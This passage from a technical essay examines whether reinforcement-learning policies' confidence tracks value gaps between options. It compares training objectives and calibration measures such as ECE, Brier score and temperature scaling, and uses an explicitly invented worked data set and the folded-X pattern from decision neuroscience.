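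*Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) studies a common version of the method that adds the entropy bonus separately at each decision. Here, an option's value is the total reward expected if the policy itself makes the later choices, excluding the bonus. When training converges, the difference between two options' logits equals the difference between their values divided by the bonus's weight.

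Under that definition, if a defender still makes random mistakes, the values of its options can differ by many different amounts, so its confidence could vary gradually even though the attacker-defender game has only two results.

O'Donoghue and colleagues obtain the exact relation only for a policy that stores a separate number for every option in every position. They say it is unlikely to hold exactly for a policy with limited capacity, though it may hold approximately for a good one. Such a policy in effect fits its log-probabilities to the values as closely as its capacity allows. The fit gives more weight to positions and choices that occur often, so the policy's confidence may follow value differences poorly in rare positions.

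### Estimating the values directly

Q-learning, the method behind the DQN in the attacker-defender study, trains a network to estimate each option's value. The training target is the option's immediate reward plus the value of the best option available afterwards, with that later value usually multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. At the optimum, each output equals the option's true value, so the difference between two outputs is the true value difference between those options.

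Value here is defined with a discount factor of 0.99 per move. A win after 3 moves is worth 0.97 and a win after 15 moves is worth 0.86, so the network should output a gap of 0.11 between them. The values also assume the best play against the training opponent, which may not play perfectly.

O'Donoghue and colleagues describe two common ways of turning estimated values into probabilities. Boltzmann exploration divides the values by a chosen temperature and applies the softmax. If two options differ in value by 0.2, the preferred one gets 55% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.1 and 99.995% at 0.02. Epsilon-greedy exploration picks a random option with a small fixed probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. If that probability is 10% and there are two options, the preferred one gets 95% whatever the gap is. The estimated values are therefore better than either set of probabilities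 for testing whether a Q-learning network tracks value differences.

Schulman and colleagues remark that Q-learning's value estimates are very inaccurate in practice, even when the method works well. A policy can choose well if its estimates rank the options correctly, but for its confidence to follow the value differences, the estimated differences must also be roughly right. If two options are worth 0.90 and 0.88, errors of 0.03 are small compared with the values but larger than the 0.02 gap between them.

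### Imitating visit counts from search

AlphaZero and related programs combine a policy with search. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe the training in detail:

1. For the current position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game.
2. The search follows a path of moves from that position. At each step it takes the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average value found so far after that move. The other is c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried.
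3. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search adds this estimate to the averages for every move on the path.
4. After a fixed number of such passes, the visit counts become the target for the policy. If A has 80 visits and B has 20, the targets are 80% and 20%. The program can also make them sharper. If it squares the counts first, the targets are 94% and 6%.
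5. Training moves the policy towards these targets with the cross-entropy loss, and the value estimate towards the final result of the game.

At the optimum, the policy predicts the share of visits each move will receive, not the chance that the move is best or its chance of winning.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) prove in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that each new visit moves the visit shares towards the distribution over moves that maximises expected search value minus λ times a KL divergence from the network's policy. The weight λ is c√N / (number of moves + N), where N is the number of visits, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√N. More search therefore gives the values more weight and the network's original preference less. If that distribution stays fixed during a search over two moves, the visit shares end up within 1 / (2 + N) of it.

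This resembles the penalty for leaving a reference policy, with one difference. Grill and colleagues find that AlphaZero's formula corresponds to the KL divergence with its two policies swapped, and the optimum is then no longer a softmax. For two moves that the network starts at 50% each, their equation reduces to

(exp(D) − exp(−D)) / 2 = gap / λ,

where D is the log-odds of the visit shares. This two-move form is a derivation from their result. Confidence still rises with the gap, but large gaps add much less than they would under a softmax. With c = 1, a gap of 0.02 gives 54% after 50 visits and 63% after 800. A gap of 0.2 gives 76% and 92%. The same gap can thus produce quite different confidence, depending on how long the program searched during training.

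Repeated training can raise the policy's confidence even when the value gap stays the same, because each round of search starts from the policy learned in the previous round. In the example with a gap of 0.02 and 800 visits, if the search values stay the same and the network copies each target exactly, its confidence is 63% after the first round, 74% after the second and 82% after the third. It keeps rising towards 100%, because the search leaves the policy unchanged only if the gap is zero or the policy is already certain. AlphaZero mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, and Trudeau and Bowling note that this also changes the targets. If the noise had the same effect as always giving an even split 25% of the weight, the confidence would settle at about 83%, or higher for larger gaps.

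The gap here is between search values, which come from the network's own estimates and may differ from the true values. If the estimates favour the wrong move, the search will visit that move more and the policy will learn to prefer it. Researchers have measured such errors in solved games. The estimates also have limited training data, because, as Trudeau and Bowling point out, a whole game provides a policy target at every turn but only one result to learn values from.

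Short searches give poor training targets for another reason. With five visits, each move's share must be a multiple of one fifth, and a good move that the search never visits gets a share of zero. Grill and colleagues tested a version of MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, that used the exact solution of the optimisation problem instead of visit counts. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it scored much higher than the original with 5 visits per decision, and their scores were comparable from about 24 visits. Most of the improvement at 5 visits came from changing the training target. The experiment measured scores rather than confidence, but it shows that visit counts from short searches are a noisy guide to the underlying values.

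*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) also replaces the visit counts. To compute the training target, it adds a multiple of each move's search value to the move's existing score and applies the softmax. For unvisited moves, it uses an estimate of the policy's average value. In Go and chess, the multiple is 50 plus the number of visits to the most visited move. If that move has 50 visits, a gap of 0.02 between the search values of two visited moves adds 2 to the log-odds of the higher-valued one. If they are the only two moves and the policy gave each 50%, the target gives the higher-valued one 88%.

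Danihelka and colleagues prove that the new target is at least as good as the old policy if the search values are correct. On a small Go board, their version of MuZero learned with only 2 visits per move, while the original failed to learn with 16 or fewer. The proof covers the quality of the policy's choices but not its final confidence. If the value gap between two options stayed the same, each round would add to the log-odds, so confidence would depend on the number of rounds as well as the gap.

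### Predicting which option people prefer

Preference models learn from comparisons in which someone picks the better of two options. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every option a score and sets

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

This is the two-option softmax again, usually trained with the cross-entropy loss. If the model fits the data, the score difference at the optimum equals the log-odds of the preference. For example, if 88% of judges prefer A, the difference is about 2. Elo ratings in chess have the same form on a different scale. In an example from Danihelka and colleagues, a 500-point lead corresponds to a 95% chance of winning.

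A score difference therefore measures how consistently people prefer one option, not how much better it is. Almost everyone would take a job that pays one dollar more than an otherwise identical one, so the model would give the two jobs very different scores. If people split evenly between two careers, the model would give them similar scores, even though the choice might matter greatly to each person.

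Score differences follow value differences if the judges all have the same values in mind and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Suppose each judge perceives the value gap between options A and B with a random error that has the same spread for every pair. The share of judges who prefer A then rises with the gap. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, the score difference is exactly proportional to the gap.

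The model also requires its predictions for different pairs to be consistent. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so the model must predict that A beats C 90% of the time. No set of scores can represent rock-paper-scissors, where each option always beats one other. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

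With little data, the scores can become too extreme. If each pair appears only once in the data, every preference looks unanimous, and a flexible network can keep reducing its loss by pushing the scores further apart.

### The objectives compared

| Objective | Meaning of confidence at the optimum | Is tracking expected at the optimum? | What limited data and capacity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best move | Probability of the label, which is 0 or 1 in a solved game | No | Confidence may rise with the gap if close choices are harder to judge |
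| Maximise expected reward | Certainty about the best option | No | Unfinished training can produce tracking, mixed with how often each position occurs |
| Expected reward plus entropy bonus | Log-odds equal the gap divided by the bonus weight | Yes, for the values that the objective defines | The relation becomes approximate and may be poor in rare positions |
| Q-learning | None until the designer chooses a rule for turning values into probabilities | Yes for the estimated values; for probabilities, it depends on the rule | Errors in the estimates can be larger than the gap |
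| Imitate visit counts | Expected share of search visits | Partly, for the gap in search values, and depending on search length, noise and rounds of training | Errors in the value estimates carry over to the policy, and short searches give coarse targets |
| Predict preferences (Bradley-Terry) | How often people prefer the option | Only if people disagree more when the gap is smaller | Few comparisons can make the scores too extreme |

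## How should such a test be carried out?

Different training objectives tie confidence to different kinds of value, so a test of tracking has to start by stating which value it uses. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Define the payoff and how play continues after the choice, then compute the value of each option on that definition.
2. Choose positions by a rule that ignores the policy's confidence.
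3. Decide in advance how to treat ties and positions with several equally good moves.
4. For each choice, record the raw scores, the true values, the game it came from, the training run and the checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at one point in training).
5. Compare the logit difference with the value gap, and confidence with the size of the gap, separately for correct and wrong choices.
6. Compare confidence with how often the policy is right and with how much value it loses.
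7. Repeat the analysis on other training runs and checkpoints.

The calculations in this section that no source is named for are illustrations.

### Choosing the reference value

Where a solver exists, it can compute the result under perfect play exactly. But in a win-or-lose game such as the attacker-defender game, each choice then either decides the result or makes no difference. The test can show whether the policy is more confident when the choice is decisive, but not whether its confidence rises gradually with the difference in value between the options. Perfect-play results also don't reflect how hard a win is to carry out.

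The value against a specific opponent can vary more gradually, because an imperfect opponent leaves some chance of winning from lost positions. The experimenter fixes the opponent's program, including any randomness, and computes the best expected payoff after each option. These values don't reveal mistakes that the opponent never punishes, and results for one opponent may not carry over to another, as the attacker-defender study showed for win rates.

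The experimenter can estimate an option's value under the policy's own play by starting from that option many times, letting the policy make all later choices and averaging the payoffs. Policy gradient training uses this value. The gap between two options can understate the importance of the choice if the policy plays badly afterwards. If the policy wins only 10% of the games it could have won, the gap between a forced win and a forced loss is just 10 percentage points. Small gaps also take many games to measure. When both options win about half the time, estimating the difference with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 games from each.

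The expected score counts the margin of victory, such as points in Go. It captures small differences between options but gives no extra weight to winning. Raising a winning margin from 20 points to 30 therefore counts as a larger improvement than turning a one-point loss into a one-point win.

For games without a full solution, the reference is often a strong engine's estimate, which depends on how long the engine searches. In moha and Spight's forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates* (2018), one contributor analysed a professional game with the Go program Leela Zero. With 1,600 simulated continuations per move, Black's moves looked 3.2 percentage points worse on average than the program's own choices. With 51,200, the gap was 0.4 points, and it barely changed with a million. In an amateur game, the gap fell only from 2.5 to 1.5 points between 1,600 and 409,600 continuations. These are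 only two games, but they show that a short search can exaggerate regret several times over. Contributors also noted that these win rates are for the program playing against itself, and that stronger networks give more extreme figures for the same advantage.

The engine's errors matter most when the options are close in value. If the true gap is 0.02 and the typical error in the estimated gap is 0.03, the test misjudges which option is better about a quarter of the time. Such random errors usually make the policy's confidence appear to follow the true gaps less closely than it does, while mistakes common to the engine and the policy make it appear to follow them more closely.

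The experimenter must also define what counts as correct. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) study robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. They use the probability a policy gives to its chosen action to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed, and they test how well this works. A test of a game policy's choices should compare its confidence with whether it picked the better option, and leave the result of the game to a separate test.

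### Choosing the positions

Positions from the policy's own games show how it behaves in use. But successive positions in a game resemble each other, so 1,000 choices from 50 games carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. The policy's play also determines which positions appear, so if it always avoids sharp fights, the sample will contain few of them.

A uniform sample of all legal positions doesn't depend on any player's habits, but it may consist largely of positions that would not come up in sensible play. If the policy's confidence tracks value differences poorly in those positions, that may have little effect on how well it plays.

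Sampling equal numbers of positions from each band of value gap makes the shape of the relation between confidence and the gap easiest to see, because it guarantees enough large and small gaps. But the bands occur in different proportions in actual play, so calibration and average regret over the whole sample don't describe play. The experimenter can correct for this by weighting each band by its share of the positions met in play.

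Some test positions should come from outside the training distribution. Raghu and colleagues trained their defenders on a mixture of starting positions for variety. Defenders trained on a single easy distribution, in which most positions were very similar, performed significantly worse on a different one. Positions used in training also need a separate analysis, since the network may have memorised the answers.

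### Ties and several equally good moves

If two options have the same value, neither choice is an error. Counting every such choice as correct would raise the accuracy without showing any skill, so the calibration measures should exclude ties. The test of whether confidence tracks value differences should still include them, since confidence should be near 50% when the options are tied.

With more than two options, the highest single probability can be misleading. Suppose three equally good winning moves each get 30% and a losing move gets 10%. The highest probability is only 30%, although the policy puts 90% on winning moves. To check calibration, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all the best moves and compare the total with how often a move drawn from the policy is one of them.

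It is easier to test whether confidence tracks value differences on pairs of moves. For moves A and B, dividing A's probability by the sum of both probabilities gives the confidence the policy would have in A if these were the only options. This leaves the logit difference between them unchanged. A position with seven legal moves gives 21 pairs, but they aren't 21 independent observations because they share the same position.

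### Training runs, checkpoints and policy churn

A large sample of choices from one network gives precise figures about that network but very little information about the training method. The experimenter should therefore compute every measure separately for each training run and report the spread between runs, rather than pool the choices as if one network had made them.

The choice of checkpoint matters too, because a network's preferences can change quickly even when its results don't. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single Q-learning update on Atari games changed a network's preferred action in about 9% of states for one type of program and 6% for another. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

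These changes continued after performance had levelled off. In Pong, where play was arguably already optimal, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update. Much of this churn, as Schaul and colleagues call it, therefore did not improve the policy.

Such swaps are more likely when the estimates are close. Suppose an update randomly shifts a logit difference, typically by 0.2. A difference of 0.1 (52% confidence) would change sign 31% of the time, while a difference of 1 (73% confidence) would almost never change sign. Measured churn also fell substantially with a training method that widens the gap between the best and second-best estimates.

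However, actions with similar estimated values may still differ in true value. In Atari games where some actions are known to have the same effect, most swaps were not between those actions. The clearest evidence linking swaps to true values comes from Catch, a toy game small enough for Schaul and colleagues to compute those values exactly. Late in training, swaps were concentrated in states where the true gap was zero and became rarer where the choice mattered.

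The researchers attribute churn to noisy updates in networks where changing the output for one state also changes the outputs for many others. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the analysis to networks that output a policy directly. The outputs of these networks also shift on states outside the update batch.

Schaul and colleagues measure the change between two checkpoints by adding up the absolute changes in the options' probabilities and halving the total. With two options, this is the size of the change in either option's probability. A move from 52% to 48% reverses the preference but scores only 0.04, less than a move from 95% to 75%, which scores 0.20 and leaves the preference unchanged. A test of tracking should therefore record the size of the change and the number of reversals in each gap band, using several checkpoints a few updates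 apart and others much further apart. Reversals make little difference to the value obtained if they occur only at the smallest gaps, but if they also occur at large gaps, results from a single checkpoint are unreliable.

### A worked data set

In the following invented data set, a policy makes 1,000 choices between two options whose true values differ by 0.1, 0.5 or 2 points. The policy shows only three levels of confidence. Each cell gives the number of correct choices out of the total.

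| Value gap | 65% confident | 78% confident | 88% confident | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 168 of 280 | 48 of 80 | 24 of 40 | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| 0.5 | 48 of 60 | 144 of 180 | 48 of 60 | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| 2 | 19 of 20 | 57 of 60 | 209 of 220 | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| All gaps | 235 of 360 (65.3%) | 249 of 320 (77.8%) | 281 of 320 (87.8%) | 765 of 1,000 (76.5%) |

One method plots each choice as a point, with the signed value gap (A's value minus B's) on one axis and the signed logit difference (A's logit minus B's) on the other. If the logit difference tends to be above zero where the value gap is zero, the policy favours whichever option is called A. Here, the better option's logit is higher by an average of 0.18 at a gap of 0.1, 0.77 at 0.5 and 1.58 at 2. The policy passes because this average rises with the gap. The rise isn't proportional, since the gap grows twentyfold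 and the average only about ninefold.

Average confidence rises with the gap, from 69.9% to 77.4% to 84.5% across the three gaps. These averages are exactly the same for right and wrong choices, so confidence rises with the gap even on errors, as it did in the attacker-defender study. In a folded-X pattern, confidence on errors would fall as the gap grew.

**Correctness against confidence with the gap held fixed.** A logistic regression can test whether confidence carries information about correctness beyond the size of the gap. It fits

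log-odds of being correct = a + b × size of the logit difference.

A calibrated policy would have a = 0 and b = 1. Here b is 0.98 when all choices share a single constant a, but exactly 0 when each gap band has its own constant. The policy's confidence therefore predicts correctness only because both rise with the gap. At a gap of 0.1, for instance, the policy is right 60% of the time whether it is 65%, 78% or 88% confident.

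Fitting a separate constant for each gap size is safer than fitting a single linear term for the gap. If accuracy doesn't change linearly with the gap, confidence can pick up part of the gap's effect and seem informative when it isn't.

**Reliability diagram and expected calibration error.** Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the standard method. It sorts choices into bins by confidence and plots the share correct in each bin against the average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the distances from it:

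ECE = sum over bins of (choices in bin / all choices) × |share correct − average confidence|.

The maximum calibration error is the largest of these distances. With one bin per confidence level, the ECE is 0.2 percentage points and the maximum is 0.3, so the policy passes almost perfectly.

**Brier score.** This is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the choice is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

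The policy's Brier score is 0.171, where lower is better. A policy with the same accuracy but 76.5% confidence in every choice would score 0.180. Like the cross-entropy loss, the Brier score improves when confidence is better calibrated and when it better separates right choices from wrong ones. Zollo and Zemel note that the two losses treat confident errors differently. A wrong choice can add at most 1 to the sum behind the Brier score, but its cross-entropy loss has no upper limit.

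**AUROC.** The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve measures how well confidence ranks correct choices above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly picked correct choice has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one:

AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong choice in which the correct choice has higher confidence, with each tied pair counted as half.

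A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The policy scores 0.64 overall but exactly 0.5 within each gap band.

**Regret by confidence band.** Average regret is the total value lost in a band divided by the number of choices.

| Confidence | Errors at gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 | Total regret | Regret per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 112, 12, 1 | 19.2 points | 0.053 |
| 78% | 32, 36, 3 | 27.2 points | 0.085 |
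| 88% | 16, 12, 11 | 29.6 points | 0.093 |

The policy's most confident choices are right most often, but they lose the most value per choice because more of their errors occur where the value gap between options is largest. Correcting the 360 least confident choices would remove 53% of the errors but only 25% of the lost value.

The policy would no longer be well calibrated on a different mixture of gaps. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 choices had a gap of 0.1, 150 a gap of 0.5 and 50 a gap of 2, and that the policy behaved the same way within each band. The choices it made with 88% confidence would then be right only 73% of the time, and the ECE would rise from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points without any change in the network.

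### How bins distort the calibration error

The invented policy has only three confidence levels, so each level is its own bin. A real network's confidence can take any value in a range, so the experimenter has to choose the bin boundaries.

If bins are too wide, opposite errors can cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example. A forecaster gives a probability of 25% half of the time and 75% the other half, but the event always has a 50% chance. Every forecast is wrong by 25 percentage points. If all the forecasts go into a single bin, their average is 50%, which matches the frequency of the event, so the measured error is zero.

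Bins that are too narrow contain too few choices, so chance inflates the measured error. Suppose a policy is perfectly calibrated, and each bin contains 20 choices, each with an 80% probability of being right. By chance alone, the share correct in a bin will typically differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points. The ECE takes absolute differences, so deviations above and below 80% don't cancel, and the policy gets a measured error of about 7 points. With 100 choices per bin, the measured error is about 3 points.

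Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, demonstrated this bias by simulating outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model, with confidence levels distributed like those of a real image classifier. With 200 examples in 15 equal-width bins, the method systematically produced large calibration errors. Even the three-level policy in the worked data set, if perfectly calibrated, would typically have an ECE of almost 2 points, so its ECE of 0.2 is lower than a real sample would usually give.

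There is no single best number of bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes the trade-off for statistical tests of calibration. Bins must be narrow enough to reveal a small miscalibration, but once they are, using four times as many halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. Equal-count bins are particularly useful for policies, which often assign close to 100% confidence to most of their choices.

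Roelofs and colleagues also propose increasing the number of bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. This method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which they justify for networks trained with losses such as cross-entropy. The assumption is less safe for a policy trained on rewards, and the method would hide a drop in accuracy among a policy's most confident choices.

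*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second model that predicts the outcome from the first model's output. Its result then depends on how well that second model fits. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, avoid both bins and a fitted model. They sort the choices by confidence and compute

(1/n) × sum of (outcome − confidence) × (next outcome − next confidence).

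Neighbours in the sorted list have almost the same confidence. If the policy is calibrated there, positive and negative products of the two differences cancel out, so the average is zero. If it is overconfident by 10 percentage points, the products average 0.01, the square of the error. In the 25% and 75% example, the average would be about 0.0625, or 25 points squared, whereas the single bin showed no error. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls far below it only if calibration rises and falls sharply as confidence changes. Chatterjee and Barber also show that some such condition is unavoidable, because no estimator is accurate for every pattern of miscalibration, however large the sample.

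### Too few errors at large gaps

The data set in the worked example has 1,000 choices but only 15 errors at a gap of 2. Those errors account for 30 of the 76 points of lost value, and they are the only evidence of how confident the policy is when it makes its worst mistakes.

If the 300 choices in this band are independent, the 95% range for the true error rate runs from about 3% to 8%. The standard error of b in the regression is 0.18 when the three bands share a slope, but 0.63 when b is estimated from the largest gap alone, so confidence could still be quite informative at large gaps. The difference in regret per choice between the 65% and 88% bands is also less than two standard errors, so a new sample could reverse their order.

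The test needs many choices with large gaps, since at a 5% error rate it takes about 2,000 of them to collect 100 errors. Adding choices with small gaps would barely help. If the choices come from whole games, the experimenter can estimate the uncertainty by resampling games instead of individual choices, because one misunderstanding may produce several errors in the same game. If a band of gap sizes has no errors, the experimenter should leave its average confidence on errors blank, because that average is undefined.

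### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a policy's raw scores by one positive number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers the policy's confidence in every decision, and one below 1 raises it, but the preferred option never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. They also show that temperature scaling works equally well on the logarithms of the probabilities, which is useful if the raw scores aren't available.

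The usual method is to fit the temperature on a separate set of examples by minimising the cross-entropy loss. In one image classifier tested by Guo and colleagues, this reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing the classifier's answers.

Doubling every logit difference in the worked data set shows what changes and what doesn't. The three confidence levels become 78%, 93% and 98%.

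| Measure | Original policy | With doubled logit differences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Average confidence | 76.5% | 89.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Regression slope b, one constant | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Regression slope b, one constant per gap band | 0 | 0 |
| Average regret | 0.076 | 0.076 |

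The version with doubled logits fails the calibration test, but its confidence ranks the choices in the same order as before, so it tracks the value gap equally well. A temperature of 2 restores the original figures. No temperature can make confidence informative among choices with similar value gaps, because rescaling can't reorder them.

The regression slope is closely related to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958. According to Mattei and Loureiro, a slope above 1 in his test means the probabilities follow the right pattern but don't vary enough, and a slope between 0 and 1 means they vary too much. The doubled policy's slope of 0.49 falls in the second range.

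Fitting the temperature fails if the separate set contains no errors. The loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which would make the policy 100% confident in everything. This can easily happen with a small set of easy positions. A policy with a 5% error rate makes no errors in 40 choices about 13% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that scaling can't make a policy more confident than it was.

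When comparing several policies, it helps to report calibration both before and after scaling, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) does for image classifiers. Otherwise, a difference in overall confidence can hide other differences between the networks. The scaled probabilities should serve only as reported confidence. If a program samples its moves from the policy, playing with the scaled probabilities would change how often it picks each move, even though its preferred move stays the same.

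## Why can confidence grow with the value gap even on wrong choices?

A simple and widely used model of errors predicts that a policy is least confident when it makes its worst mistakes. But Raghu and colleagues found that their network's confidence in the attacker-defender game rose with the potential difference even on wrong choices. A neural network can violate the error model's assumptions in several ways. Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not reported findings.

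### Independent noise predicts low confidence on large errors

Suppose that option A is better than option B by a gap g, and that the network's logit difference is the true gap plus random noise:

logit difference = g + noise.

In every position, the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policy errs when the noise is below −g, because the logit difference is then negative and favours B. This happens 31% of the time at a gap of 0.5 and 2.3% of the time at a gap of 2.

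Let x be the strength of the policy's preference for B when it errs. A wrong preference of strength x requires noise of exactly −(g + x), and the bell curve gives this a relative likelihood of

exp(−(g + x)² / 2) = exp(−g² / 2) × exp(−x² / 2) × exp(−g × x).

The first factor is the same for every x, and the second doesn't depend on the gap. The third falls as x grows, and it falls faster when the gap is large. At a gap of 0.5, a wrong preference of 1 is 37% as likely as one close to 0. At a gap of 2 it is only 8% as likely. When an error does occur at a large gap, the logit difference has therefore usually crossed zero by a small margin. The average is

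mean wrong preference = φ(g) / Φ(−g) − g,

where φ(g) is the height of the bell curve at g and Φ(−g) is the share of the curve below −g. On correct choices, the third factor becomes exp(+g × x), so the mean preference grows with the gap.

| Value gap | Share of choices wrong | Mean preference when right | Mean preference when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
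| 2 | 2.3% | 2.06 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.00 | 0.28 |

A logit difference of 0.64 corresponds to 65% confidence, and one of 0.37 to 59%. On a graph of confidence against the size of the gap, the line for correct choices rises and the line for errors falls, which researchers call the folded-X pattern. The name comes from plotting confidence against the signed gap, where the lines for choosing A and for choosing B cross at zero and form an X. Using only the size of the gap folds that X in half.

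The result depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose that in 19 positions out of 20 the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but in the twentieth, which the network badly misjudges, it has a standard deviation of 5. The mean wrong preference then rises from 0.87 at a gap of 0.5 to 1.69 at a gap of 2. The badly misjudged positions cause only 7% of the errors at the smaller gap but 44% at the larger one, because ordinary noise rarely changes the choice there. A few such positions can therefore make confidence in wrong choices rise with the gap instead of fall, even if they are no more common at large gaps.

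Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs (2016), in *A Mathematical Framework for Statistical Decision Confidence*, aimed to make predictions that don't depend on the structure of the noise, but they define confidence as the probability of being right given the evidence. An observer who computes that probability can discount an extreme estimate that is likely to be unreliable. A network's raw logit difference doesn't necessarily include this correction.

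### Evidence from rats and people

The folded-X pattern comes from neuroscience, where the strength of the evidence for the right answer takes the place of the value gap. In *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008) trained rats to sort odours into two categories and made some choices harder by using odours close to the boundary. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that closely matched the predictions of confidence models. According to the review of evidence in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence* (Rausch and Zehetleitner, 2019), the rats' willingness to wait for a reward also fits the pattern.

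In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) had five people listen to a separate stream of clicks in each ear and choose the faster one, in 22,427 trials altogether. The average rates ranged from 50 clicks per second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. After each choice, the participants rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5. As the difference between the streams grew, every participant's ratings rose on correct choices and fell on errors.

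In a second task, 27 people chose the more populous of two countries without being told whether they were right. Their confidence on errors also fell as the ratio of the populations grew, so the pattern doesn't require long practice or feedback.

When the two click streams gave no evidence either way, ratings averaged about 3, the middle of the scale. The noise model predicts this apparent overconfidence. If the true gaps are spread evenly over a wide range, and A and B are equally often the better option, an observer whose estimate has size x should have confidence Φ(x), the share of the bell curve below x. When the options are exactly tied, the estimate is pure noise, and Φ(x) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so it averages 0.75. A calibrated policy with noisy estimates can therefore be well above 50% confident on tied options, because it can't tell from its estimate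 that they are tied.

Rausch and Zehetleitner showed by simulation that the 0.75 figure holds only when the value gaps vary continuously over a wide range. In a game scored as win, draw or loss, the gaps have only a few possible sizes, so 0.75 is the wrong benchmark for options tied in value.

A person can judge the same clicks differently on two occasions, but a trained network normally gives the same position the same scores every time. When Kumaran and colleagues looked for the folded-X pattern in language models, they therefore made many images with equally strong evidence but different irrelevant details. In a game, different positions with the same value gap can provide this variation. The noise is then the network's error on each position, and these errors may not be equally large at every gap.

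### Errors that scale with the position

Suppose that the value gap and the network's errors are both four times larger in large positions than in small ones. The gap is 0.5 in small positions and 2 in large ones, and the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 4. The policy chooses wrongly 31% of the time in both groups, but when it does, its mean logit preference for the worse option is 0.64 in small positions and 2.56 in large ones. A logit difference of 0.64 gives 65% confidence, and one of 2.56 gives 93%.

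A simple linear network for the attacker-defender game shows how this could happen. With K = 4, as in the earlier examples, a piece's potential doubles with each level, from 0.0625 at level 0 to 0.5 at level 3, but the network gives every piece a weight of 1 regardless of level. Its logit difference is the number of pieces in one set minus the number in the other, so the network favours destroying the set with more pieces.

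| Set A | Set B | Potentials of A and B | True gap | Wrong preference for destroying B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece at level 2 | Two pieces at level 0 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 73% |
| Two pieces at level 2 | Four pieces at level 0 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 88% |
| One piece at level 3 | Two pieces at level 1 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 73% |

The "true gap" here is the difference in potential between A and B. The network should destroy A in all three positions, but it favours destroying B. The second position has twice as many pieces of each kind as the first. This doubles both the true gap and the wrong preference, so confidence in the wrong choice rises from 73% to 88%.

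The error also has worse consequences in the second position, where the network is more confident. In the first, destroying B leaves one piece, which moves up to level 3, and the defender can still destroy it on the next turn. In the second, two pieces move up to level 3. The attacker then puts one in each set, and whichever piece survives reaches the top, so the defender loses the game.

The third position is the first with every piece moved up one level. This doubles the true gap but doesn't change the number of pieces, so the network is still 73% confident. Confidence on wrong choices rises with the gap only if whatever increases the gap also increases the network's mistaken score.

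The same reasoning applies to any linear network without a constant term. Doubling every count doubles every logit difference, including those with the wrong sign. But wrong weights don't always produce the reversal. Across boards of similar size, the error depends on where the pieces stand, which can act much like independent noise and bring the folded-X pattern back. The reversal is more likely in a sample that mixes small and large boards.

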